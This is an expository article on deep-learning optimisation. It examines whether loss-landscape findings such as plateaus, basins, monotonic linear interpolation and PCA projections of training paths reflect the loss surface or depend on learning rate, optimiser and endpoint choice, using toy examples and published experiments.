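# Testing whether loss-landscape findings survive changes of learning rate and endpoint

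## What it means to say a finding belongs to the loss surface

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and the loss is a number that measures how badly they fit. For a fixed network design and a fixed set of examples, the loss depends only on the weights. The loss surface, or loss landscape, is the loss as a function of all the weights; the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines it as the graph of that function. With two weights, one could draw it as hills and valleys over a plane. Networks in practical use have millions or billions of weights, and researchers know their surfaces mainly at the points they have measured.

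Most of those places come from training runs. An optimiser, the algorithm that changes the weights, starts from random values and repeats one kind of step many times. In the simplest case, gradient descent, the step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so the update subtracts it to lower the loss. The learning rate η, also called the step size, scales the update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so two runs from the same starting weights can follow different paths.

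The trajectory of a run is the sequence of weight settings it passes through, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of one of them. An endpoint is any weight setting that a researcher uses to define a line or plane or to make a comparison, usually the initial or final weights. A transition is a rapid change during training in the loss, the network's behaviour or a geometric measure. A basin is roughly a single region of low loss, though studies differ on what counts as a single region.

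When a network is observed to cross a transition or settle in a basin, the observation may reflect the loss surface, but the learning rate or the choice of endpoints can also produce it. Papers often treat such observations as discoveries about the loss surface.

### A surface with two weights

The difficulty already shows up on a surface small enough to work out by hand:

L(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)²

The loss ½(1 − ab)² measures the error of a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that should turn 1 into 1. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) and *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) analyse gradient descent on this loss. One step with learning rate η replaces a with a + η(1 − ab)b, and b with b + η(1 − ab)a.

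The gradient is zero only at the origin and on the curve ab = 1. The loss is zero on the curve, so every point there is a global minimum. The origin, where the loss is ½, is a saddle. Near the origin, the loss falls with distance from it along the line a = b, where it equals ½(1 − a²)², and rises along a = −b, where it equals ½(1 + a²)².

The minima all have the same loss, but their curvature differs. At a minimum, the matrix of second derivatives has two eigenvalues, 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it. The second eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and grows without limit further out along the curve. *Product-Stability* (2026) gives the same result for a wider family of losses that depend only on the product of two weights.

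Three runs of gradient descent on this surface give the following losses.

| Start (a, b) | η | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Settles near | a² + b² there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.063 | 0.022 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.008 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 |
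| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.486 | 0.483 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 0.021 | (1, 1) | 2.00 |

The first two runs share a starting point. At η = 0.1 the loss falls at every step. At η = 0.5 it stays at exactly ½ for two steps and then drops sharply, which looks like a plateau and then a sudden transition on a loss curve. The weights jump over the valley from (2, 0) to (2, 1), then back to (1.5, 0), and happen to land at the same height each time, although that part of the surface has no plateau.

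The run from (0.1, 0.1) also stalls and then drops, but it stalls because it starts near the saddle, where the gradient is small. Halving the learning rate distinguishes the two cases. With η halved to 0.25, gradient descent from (2, 0) reaches a minimum in one step, without stalling. With η halved to 0.05, the run from (0.1, 0.1) still stalls, for about twice as many steps.

The runs from (2, 0) also end at different minima. At η = 0.5, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η = 4, which rules out the minimum near (2.04, 0.49). Liang and Montúfar define a point's basin of attraction as the set of starts from which gradient descent, at a given step size, converges to it. By this definition, (2, 0) belongs to one minimum's basin at η = 0.1 and to another's at η = 0.5. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use "loss basin" for a low-loss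 region whose points can be joined by straight lines, a definition that does not depend on the learning rate. "The network fell into a different basin" can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

### Three claims that papers run together

Someone who reports a plateau, a transition or a basin may be making a *surface claim*, which is that the feature belongs to the loss function itself. The saddle at the origin of the toy surface is an example, since it follows from the formula and would exist even if nobody had ever run an optimiser. A *region claim* is the weaker claim that the feature lies in the part of the surface that common optimisers visit. A *run claim* is only that the feature appeared in one particular run.

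Nobody can verify a claim about a real network's loss surface from a formula, so the cleanest test is to remove the optimiser. "Guess and check" does this by drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) used it to study whether trained networks do well on unseen examples because of gradient descent or because most weight settings that fit the training data do well anyway. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified network built from products of matrices. For certain activations, including the linear one, they proved that the guessed solutions do worse on unseen examples as the network gets wider, until they are no better than chance. For the linear activation with suitably normalised random weights, they also proved that the solutions do better as the network gets deeper,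 until they are perfect.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, drew weights uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit the data, for standard ReLU networks. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then a random fit by a larger network of width W and depth D has an error rate on new data of about wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because the small network sits inside the large one in so many slightly different ways that these good settings take up more volume than the bad ones. This is consistent with the result on width, since the bound also weakens as W grows.

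Some of the good generalisation seems to remain without any optimiser, though how much depends on the architecture. Even this test involves a choice, because picking weights at random requires a distribution over them, which the loss function does not supply.

It is also not enough to show that a feature exists somewhere on the loss surface. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a search for two-dimensional slices of a real network's loss surface that match chosen pictures, and the search succeeded for every picture of adequate size. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, then proved that such slices exist for any large enough network and any dataset. Their construction sets the first layer's weights to zero, so the input has no effect, and uses a few of that layer's biases (constants added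 to each unit) as coordinates. The remaining layers are then a function of those coordinates alone, and a large network can approximate any such function, including one that makes the loss trace the chosen picture. In a second construction, the picture also contains a point whose loss is close to the global minimum. Stating that the surface contains a region of a certain shape is therefore nearly uninformative unless one adds how much of the surface has that shape, or how near the region lies to the weights that people use.

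Testing a claim about a region of the loss surface requires changing the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and starting point while keeping the network and data fixed. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits. They compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of curvature to choose its direction, using 75 random starts for each optimiser. The quasi-Newton runs reached deeper minima that SGD did not reach, and those minima lay further apart. Both optimisers ran on the same surfaces, so a description of "the minima" based on the SGD runs alone would have described only where SGD goes. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser generally affects what kind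 of solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there.

A run claim can be tested simply by repeating the run with a new random seed or data order. Even a tiny change can alter the outcome. Kwok and colleagues trained a network for a while, made two copies, slightly altered one, and continued training both with the same data order and randomness. Altering a single weight reliably sent the copies to different solutions early in training, but not later. Liang and Montúfar proved that gradient descent can be even more sensitive on the toy surface. Near the largest learning rate at which a given start still converges (about 0.83 for starts around (2, 0)), arbitrarily small changes to the start can send gradient descent to minima arbitrarily far out along the curve, or to the saddle.

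### What passing or failing a check establishes

If a feature vanishes at another setting, the claim has to cover only the settings where the feature appears. Several earlier studies reported "progressive sharpening", a rise in the loss surface's steepest curvature during training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports the opposite for the first phase of language-model training, in which the weights moved from sharper regions to flatter ones. The earlier measurements may well be right, but the claim that "training sharpens" has to be limited to certain networks, stages of training and optimisers.

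However, a feature that disappears when the run changes may still be on the surface. The run from (2, 0) at η = 0.1 never goes near the origin, so its loss curve has no trace of the saddle there. The failed check shows only that the saddle doesn't appear in every run's loss curve.

A feature that survives testing has been tested only against the causes that somebody varied. For example, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, trained a network, took its final weights as the endpoint, and then repeated the identical run. At each step of the repeat, they measured the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to the endpoint, which is positive when the downhill direction points at least slightly toward the endpoint. The cosine was almost always positive. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, it was never negative and mostly lay between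 0.0075 and 0.02. The pattern held across random seeds, optimisers, batch sizes, network sizes and training lengths from 100 to 280 epochs (passes through the data).

In all of those variations, the endpoint was still the last point of the run under study. Guille-Escuret and colleagues saw this problem and compared their result with a random walk, which has no loss surface. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are nearly at right angles to one another. With T − t steps of equal length s left, the distance to the end of the walk is about s√(T − t), and the dot product of the next step with the vector to the end is about s². The cosine between them is therefore about 1/√(T − t), which is always positive. With 10,000 steps left, it is about 0.01, which is within the range measured on CIFAR-10.

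So the finding holds, but in a narrower form than the paper's title suggests. A positive cosine, even one of the right size, is weak evidence about the surface. The networks differ from the walk in that their cosine stays roughly level for most of training, while the walk's keeps climbing. A positive value is also not guaranteed, since the cosine does turn negative on two artificial functions built for the paper.

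A comparison can also change more than one thing at once. Yu and Morozov's two optimisers differed in their use of curvature, but the quasi-Newton method also used the whole training set at every step, while SGD used batches of 64 images. Their result shows that the choice of optimiser matters, but not which of these differences is responsible. Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that learning rate and network width have similar effects on the curvature of the regions that training explores. Since changing the width alters the loss surface and changing the learning rate does not, a shift in measured curvature alone cannot show whether the surface has changed.

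### Whether unvisited regions count

There is a serious case for studying only the parts of the loss surface that optimisers typically reach. Singh, He and colleagues open *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (ICLR 2025) with the statement that loss landscapes imply optimisation trajectories, "but also vice versa". The ordinary view is that the surface fixes which paths are possible, and Singh and colleagues add that the learning rate, momentum, batch size and other settings select the paths optimisers take. They suggest that regions typical trajectories never meet "might as well not be in the landscape at all", which leaves an "effective loss landscape" determined by the realised trajectories. An earlier version of the paper, *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024), describes trajectories as the probes through which researchers reach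 the landscape. *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) had already proposed, on similar grounds, that analysis can concentrate on reachable regions.

Singh and colleagues' measurements show how much the settings matter. They trained an image classifier, ResNet50, with a standard recipe, then again with parts of the recipe removed. Momentum carries some of each step over into the next, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. For each run they averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of checkpoints, which equals 1 if the weights only grow or shrink along one direction. The average was 0.764 with the full recipe, 0.901 without momentum, 0.931 without weight decay and 0.979 without either. The momentum result is clearer evidence for their argument, because under plain SGD weight decay amounts to an extra penalty in the loss, so removing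 it also changes the surface that the optimiser descends.

The theorem on low-dimensional patterns supports their position. If a large network's surface contains every such pattern, listing its contents is not much use, and it is sensible to focus on the part that training visits. The weak point is the word "typical". In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on copies of the training images with random labels, then trained them normally from those weights. Using plain SGD, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy from either kind of start, but its accuracy on new images was 84.8% from random weights and 56.0% from the prepared ones. The poor minima were already on the surface, but ordinary runs had not reached them. Adding data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and a penalty on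 large weights almost closed the gap, to 94.7% against 94.2%.

Whether part of the loss surface counts as "unvisited" therefore depends on the training recipe. If the question is what a standard recipe will do, the effective landscape is probably the right thing to study, and the poor minima that Liu and colleagues found can be left out. Those minima become relevant again if the question is what a different start or optimiser would do. Anyone who relies on the effective landscape should state the starts, optimisers and settings that define it, because changing any of them may lead training to other parts of the surface.

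## Straight-line paths from initial to final weights

Training follows a winding path through a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers often study the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones instead. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) introduced this approach in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* and found that the loss usually falls smoothly along the line. They took this as a sign that the networks were easy to train. Between 2020 and 2022, other researchers found that the shape of the loss curve along the line also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser, the starting point and the method of mixing the two sets of weights.

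### How the measurement works

Let θ₀ be the initial weights and θ_T the final ones. The points on the line between them are

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its initial and final values. The researcher picks a grid of α values, builds the network for each one, computes its loss on the training or test data, and plots the loss against α. No training happens along the line, and the run itself usually takes a different route.

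Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance. The network keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training, but averages from the end of training do not fit a network halfway along the line, so they need to be recomputed. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) did this at each of 50 values of α with a full pass through the training data, which adds about 50 epochs of computation per line. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) moved the running averages from their initial to their final values in one block of a network, and these averages alone seemed to determine the curve for the whole block. A bump on such a curve may therefore come from ill-fitting statistics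 and have little to do with the weights.

A path has the *monotonic linear interpolation* property if the loss never rises as α grows. To measure how badly a path fails, Lucas and colleagues call it Δ-monotonic if

L(α₂) − L(α₁) < Δ for all α₁ < α₂

The smallest Δ that works is in effect the height of the largest rise in loss along the line. The usual loss barrier is a poor measure here because it compares the highest loss on the line with the average loss of the two ends. The initial weights have a high loss, so even a line on which the loss never rises has a "barrier" of half the total drop.

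The toy surface L(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)² shows how much the loss along a straight path depends on the endpoints. The two weights are equal along each line below, so setting a = b = c gives a loss of ½(1 − c²)².

| Start | End | α = 0 | α = 1/3 | α = 2/3 | α = 1 | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.281 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (1, 1) | 0.281 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0 | 0.219 |
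| (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) | 0.281 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |

The line from (−0.5, −0.5) to (1, 1) passes through the saddle at the origin, so the loss rises from 0.281 to 0.5 before it falls. Gradient descent with a small learning rate would instead end at (−1, −1), and the loss decreases all the way along the line to that minimum. The networks at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function because the two minus signs cancel. Whether the line from this start to the trained function crosses a barrier therefore depends on which of the two minima is used as the endpoint.

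A loss that falls along the straight line is also weak evidence about what happened during training. The earlier run from (2, 0) at η = 0.5 jumped back and forth across the valley before it settled near (1.46, 0.68). On the straight line between those points, ab grows steadily from 0 to 1 and the loss falls smoothly. Lucas and colleagues found that the loss also fell smoothly along the line for some very unstable runs of real networks.

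### The original finding, and what happens when the start moves

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to avoid an ambiguity in ordinary loss curves. When the loss stays constant for a long time, the weights may be stuck in a flat region, oscillating around a minimum or moving around an obstacle, and the curve looks the same in each case.

They tested seven models that did well on standard benchmarks, including networks for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and a recurrent language model. On most of the lines, the loss fell in a smooth, nearly convex curve. They found no small bumps between grid points when they checked an MNIST network at 200 values of α along the whole line, 200 more in the first hundredth and 200 in the last. The CIFAR-10 network, however, had a shallow barrier near its initial weights, and a generative model had a second local minimum with high loss, which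 SGD had gone around. The two-weight network used for the toy surface also reproduced the typical shapes.

From this they concluded that SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". They also acknowledged a serious weakness in their argument, since they had looked only at networks that perform very well. People may have searched through many settings to find the ones where optimizing with SGD is easy.

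Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, found the smooth descent again on MNIST, but not in larger networks, namely VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In those networks the test loss stayed near its initial value for most of the line and dropped only near the end. For ResNet-50, the loss did not drop at any of the 100 grid points before the final weights, so even that grid was too coarse to locate the descent.

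Frankle then moved the starting endpoint, drawing lines to the final weights from checkpoints saved during the run.

| Network | Training length (iterations) | Barrier appears for starts from about iteration | Barrier gone for starts after iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 |
| ResNet-20 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 |

The straight line to the final weights had no barrier when it started from one checkpoint, but it had one when it started from a checkpoint sixteen iterations later. Frankle offers two explanations. SGD may take poor steps early in training, or the line from the initial weights may be uninformative because an untrained network performs so badly. The plateaus make the second explanation more likely. If the loss in the middle of the line is about the same as an untrained network's, a line from untrained weights shows a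 plateau there. After a few steps of training, the loss at the start is lower, so a similar loss in the middle counts as a barrier.

### The effect of the learning rate and optimiser

Lucas and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, at eight learning rates. They used SGD and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The table gives the share of runs whose loss rose somewhere along the line, with the number of runs in brackets.

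| Learning rate | SGD, batch norm. | SGD, no batch norm. | Adam, batch norm. | Adam, no batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% (20) | 0% (4) | 17% (24) | 0% (24) |
| 0.003 | 0% (24) | 0% (8) | 68% (22) | 20% (20) |
| 0.01 | 0% (24) | 0% (12) | 83% (24) | 0% (12) |
| 0.03 | 0% (24) | 0% (20) | 100% (24) | 0% (4) |
| 0.1 | 0% (24) | 20% (20) | 100% (16) | – |
| 0.3 | 17% (24) | 0% (12) | 100% (16) | – |
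| 1.0 | 83% (24) | 0% (4) | 100% (4) | – |
| 3.0 | 100% (16) | 0% (4) | – | – |

With SGD and batch normalisation, the share is 0% at every learning rate up to 0.1 and 100% at 3.0. The learning rate changes where the run ends, and so which line the researcher draws. Each line lies on the loss surface, but whether the path is monotonic also depends on the learning rate.

The zero counts don't rule out rises. If 10% of such runs had a rise, a batch of 24 would still contain none about 8% of the time. An analysis by Lucas and colleagues of a simple bowl-shaped loss also implies that the grid can miss small rises. With this loss, noisy gradients leave the final weights scattered around the minimum. In one dimension, the loss rises at the end of the line whenever the start and end lie on opposite sides of the minimum, which should happen about half the time at any learning rate. A lower rate reduces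 the scatter, so the rises are smaller but just as frequent. If the weights start at distance 1 from the minimum and overshoot it by ε, a grid with steps of 0.02 detects the rise only when ε is above about 0.01, because with a smaller overshoot the loss at α = 0.98 is still higher than the loss at the end.

But grid effects cannot explain the large rises. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with SGD and batch normalisation, 54% of 26 ResNets had a rise, and those rises averaged 0.794. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate may carry the weights over a barrier early in training (the catapult effect), but they call their evidence inconclusive.

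The Adam columns need some care, because the same learning rate gives a different step length for each optimiser. In one MNIST network, SGD at a rate of 0.001 ended about 8 units from its initial weights, while Adam at 0.001 ended about 350 units away. To test whether Adam's directions or its step lengths cause the rises, Lucas and colleagues combined the two optimisers. Steps in Adam's direction with SGD's length gave a monotonic line in every run, while steps in SGD's direction with Adam's length gave a rise in every run. This suggests that step length causes the rises, and it is much better evidence than the plain comparison of optimisers because it changes one factor at a time.

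Their explanation is based on the network's outputs. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output for a given input traces a curve that ends at the trained network's answer. Lucas and colleagues proved that if this curve ends at the target and turns by less than a right angle in total, the squared error falls all the way, because a curve that moves away from the target must turn by at least a right angle to reach it. The curve tends to be nearly straight when the weights move only a short distance. Across their experiments, runs whose weights moved further had more rises in the loss and curves that bent more strongly, so they proposed that moving the weights a long way encourages non-monotonic paths.

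### Runs that drop out of the count

The table includes only runs that reached a training loss below 0.1. Some filter like this is reasonable, because the monotonic property concerns the path to a trained network and a failed run doesn't produce one. But the learning rate also affects which runs pass, so the columns cover different sets of runs.

Lucas and colleagues report in their text that 71% of the configurations at a learning rate of 1.0 were non-monotonic. That figure pools two SGD groups, with 20 of 24 runs non-monotonic with batch normalisation (83%) and 0 of 4 without it. The pooled figure is close to 83% mainly because few runs without batch normalisation survived. No group in the table has more than 24 runs. If both groups began with 24, then 20 runs without batch normalisation are missing at this learning rate, and the non-monotonic share of all 48 could be anywhere from 42%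 to 83%.

The exclusion of failed runs may also explain an odd pattern among the SGD runs without batch normalisation. The share with a rise goes from 0% to 20% at a rate of 0.1 and back to 0% at 0.3, while the number of surviving runs falls from 20 to 12. The configurations that produced rises at 0.1 may have failed to train at 0.3. Checking this would require the outcome for each configuration at every rate, including the failures. A fairer comparison would use only configurations that train successfully at all the rates studied and report how many runs failed at each rate.

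*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) has the same problem. It studies networks that start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. Its endpoints are the first checkpoints at which two branches of a run reach 95% test accuracy. If a branch never reaches 95%, it has no endpoint and the barrier can't be measured, even though the intervention may have changed that branch most.

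### Fifteen other starting points

Lucas and colleagues tested whether the shape was specific to one run by drawing lines to the same final weights from 15 unrelated random initialisations, for both an MNIST classifier and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. If the loss was monotonic along the line from the original initialisation, it was monotonic along the other lines too, and if the original line had a rise, so did the others. They concluded that the property is "a global property of the loss landscape" and not tied to one pair of points.

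The experiment rules out the possibility that the rise was an accident of one start, but "global" is too strong because all 15 starts came from the same random distribution as the original. In an appendix, Lucas and colleagues took the ResNet-20 solution whose lines all had a rise and drew new starts by a different scheme, which sets the last batch-normalisation layer of each block to zero. The loss fell monotonically along the lines from these starts to the same solution. The rise seen from the 15 starts is therefore a property of the region between one kind of initialisation and one solution. Anyone who repeats this check should draw starts from at least two initialisation schemes, since more samples from the same scheme will probably give similar results.

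### A middle learning rate that breaks the pattern

Vlaar and Frankle trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three fixed learning rates and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Fixed learning rate | Distance from start to end, relative to the size of the initial weights | Test loss along the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | falls monotonically |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | does not fall monotonically |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | falls monotonically |

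A researcher who had tried only learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001 would have found the same shape at both and probably concluded that the learning rate makes no difference. A sweep also needs rates between the extremes. Lucas and colleagues spaced their rates about a factor of three apart, and the share of CIFAR runs with a rise in loss along the path still moved up and down. With SGD and batch normalisation, 38% of runs had a rise at 0.003, then 12%, 6%, 24% and 35% at the next four rates. Each group has only 13 to 17 runs, so some of that variation is probably due to chance.

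Vlaar and Frankle list the path at a learning rate of 0.01 as a plateau in their summary table, but they write in their discussion that this rate "induces a barrier". In both descriptions the loss does not fall steadily, so the contrast with the other two rates stands, but it is less certain that the loss rises along the path. The size of the largest rise in each run would settle this. Averaging can also obscure the difference between a plateau and a barrier, because ten curves with bumps in different places can average to a flat curve. Under Lucas and colleagues' definition, a flat stretch counts as monotonic because the loss never rises on it.

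Vlaar and Frankle argue that this result contradicts the proposal about distance, because the runs at 0.1 travelled furthest and had no barrier. The result does show that distance is not a reliable predictor, but it is weaker evidence against a general tendency, since 1.03 and 0.88 are not far apart and the runs at 0.001, which barely moved, behaved as Lucas and colleagues would expect. Lucas and colleagues also mainly used the training loss, while Vlaar and Frankle mainly used the test loss. The test loss can rise near the end of a line because the network becomes overconfident, even while the training loss stays low.

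Weight decay also changed the shape of the loss curve along the path, again with no single trend. With little or no weight decay, the loss curve had a barrier in some runs and fell steadily in others. At 0.0001, the loss fell steadily in every run. At 0.0005, which gave the best test accuracy, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly near the end. With stronger weight decay, the plateau remained and accuracy got worse.

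### Why plateaus appear

Depth is a fairly mundane explanation for the long plateaus in modern networks. A network with r layers multiplies r sets of weights together, so if the initial weights are close to zero, scaling every layer by α scales their combined effect by about α^r. For the two-weight toy network, the loss on the line from the origin to (1, 1) is ½(1 − α²)², which drops from 0.5 to 0.13 by α = 0.7. For a chain of ten weights, the loss is ½(1 − α¹⁰)², which is still 0.47 at α = 0.7.

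*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the biases added in each layer produce a plateau in the error rate as well. A bias in the last layer is not multiplied by any later weights, so it grows in proportion to α, while the signal from the weights in a network with r layers grows like α^r. Suppose that, in the trained network, the weights give the correct class a 10-point lead and the biases give some other class a 1-point lead. The network then picks the correct class only once 10α^r exceeds α, which happens at α = 0.46 with four layers and at α = 0.77 with ten. Until then, it assigns every input to the class with the largest bias and does no better than guessing.

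Such a gap between biases can arise even if every class has the same number of examples. In a simplified model, Wang and colleagues proved that the class the network learns last ends up with the largest bias, and small experiments on MNIST showed the same order. They also observed cases where the order of the biases did not exactly follow the order of learning.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation on a ten-layer MNIST network and on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100. Networks without biases had a much shorter error plateau or none, although their loss curves looked much the same. Deeper networks and smaller initial weights had longer plateaus in both loss and error. In the most informative test, they kept both endpoints and changed only the path between them, scaling the biases in layer h by α^h so that they grew at the same rate as the signal from the weights. This shortened the error plateau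 considerably but did not change the loss curve. The error plateau was therefore largely a result of interpolating along a straight line, rather than an obstacle that training had to overcome.

### Whether the shape predicts anything

Vlaar and Frankle found no reliable link between the shape of the loss along the line and test accuracy. In two cases, a smoother line did go with better accuracy, as one might expect if it meant an easier problem. Pre-training on ImageNet gave a monotonic loss along the line and higher accuracy, and starting from a network trained on random labels, without weight decay, gave higher barriers and lower accuracy. But training on less data also gave a monotonic loss, with lower accuracy, and the fixed learning rate of 0.01 gave the least regular line of the three and the best accuracy.

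They also started new runs from the weights at the top of the barrier in networks whose lines had one. The new lines had no barrier, and average accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.1%. Starting just before or just after the barrier helped about as much, so the gain did not depend on starting at the peak. Lucas and colleagues likewise found little difference in accuracy between networks with and without a rise: 96.9% against 97.1% on MNIST, and 75.8% against 77.0% on CIFAR-10.

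Wang and colleagues used two artificial functions to challenge the link between the shape of the loss along the line and the difficulty of optimisation. The first is NP-hard to minimise, so no efficient method is known, yet its value along the line from a suitable start to the minimum is convex and falls throughout. The second has only two variables, and gradient descent with very small steps reaches its minimum from almost any start, yet its value rises by at least 5/32 along the line from many of those starts. Neither function resembles a neural network, but together they show that the difficulty of a problem cannot, in general, be inferred from the shape along the line. The measurements by Goodfellow and colleagues can therefore be right even though their explanation of SGD's success does not follow from them.

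### Lines through language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers trained with SGD, whereas language models usually rely on Adam or similar optimisers. Lucas and colleagues also trained two RoBERTa language models on Esperanto for one epoch, and the loss fell monotonically along the lines from both starting points to both solutions. These two short runs are weak evidence about language models in general, because Adam often produced rises in loss along the line in their image classifiers.

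Studies from 2026 mostly draw lines between networks that have already had some training. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) pre-trained language models with 60 to 350 million parameters and joined consecutive checkpoints, such as those at steps 1,000 and 2,000. This extends Frankle's idea of moving the start. However, they measure barriers by subtracting the average of the two end losses, which can give a sizeable barrier even if the loss never rises along the path. This can happen early in pre-training, when the loss drops quickly. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring, at 21 points, how far the loss departs from a straight line between the two end losses. That measure still counts a plateau as a barrier, so the two measures are not interchangeable with each other or with Δ.

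The amount of earlier training also matters for language models. In *Diffract* (2026), models were trained from a shared checkpoint on different kinds of text, and then their weights were mixed. The mixtures did badly when the checkpoint had been pre-trained on 20 billion tokens. When the checkpoint had 7 billion parameters and had been pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, the mixtures did clearly better than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict.

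Some of the grids have become very coarse. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) places two post-training solutions in the same basin after testing α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Accuracy at those points is good evidence against a wide barrier, but a narrow feature could fall between them. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) used 25 values of α and found such a feature in image classifiers. On lines between two trained networks whose units they had matched, accuracy had a peak about 0.2 percentage points high near α = 0.1. The five-point grid would miss this peak because it has no values between 0 and 0.25.

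## Two-dimensional pictures of a training run

A straight line from the initial to the final weights leaves out the route that training took between them. To show the route, researchers project the checkpoints onto a plane and often draw the loss over that plane as contours. The choice of plane affects both the bends in the path, which suggest changes of direction in training, and the bowls in the contours, which suggest basins. Two of the three usual ways of choosing a plane depend on where the run ended.

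### Choosing the plane

A plane needs a centre θ_c and two directions, u and v. The contours show

L(θ_c + xu + yv)

for a grid of x and y. If u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, a checkpoint θₜ appears at x = (θₜ − θ_c)·u and y = (θₜ − θ_c)·v.

The simplest choice of axes is a pair of random directions. *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks* (Moustafa, Kummer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual correction, which rescales the part of each direction for each weight matrix or bias vector to the length of the corresponding trained weights. Random directions are almost independent of the training path, but a plot along them misses almost all of its movement. Projecting a displacement in d dimensions onto a random plane keeps, on average, 2/d of its squared length. With 25 million weights, the path shrinks to about 0.03% of its true length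 and looks like a dot.

Another choice of axes is the line from the first to the last checkpoint, plus one more direction. Memmesheimer and Klos (2026), in *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes*, used this for spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. For the second axis, they removed each checkpoint's component along the line and took the direction in which the remainders varied most. They then scaled the picture to put the initial weights at (0, 0) and the final weights at (1, 0). Because both ends lie on the horizontal axis, any path that leaves the axis must turn back towards it by construction.

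The most common choice is principal component analysis (PCA) of the checkpoints. PCA finds the direction in which the checkpoints vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Each of these directions, called components, accounts for a share of the total variance, and the picture uses the first two.

The last two methods rebuild the plane whenever the endpoint changes. If a researcher cuts a 1,000-step run at step 600, Memmesheimer and Klos's method puts the weights from step 600 at (1, 0), wherever they were before, and changes both axes and the scale. PCA loses 400 checkpoints, which rotates both components. The loss surface stays the same in both cases.

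### What PCA does to a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, whose path doesn't depend on a loss surface. Their derivation, outlined below, assumes a walk of n random steps of length 1 in a space with many more than n dimensions.

1. As noted earlier, random steps in such a space are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of the positions after i and j steps is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of i and j.
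2. PCA needs only these dot products, after subtracting the mean position. The inverse of the matrix of dot products is simple: apart from one corner, it has 2 along the diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere.
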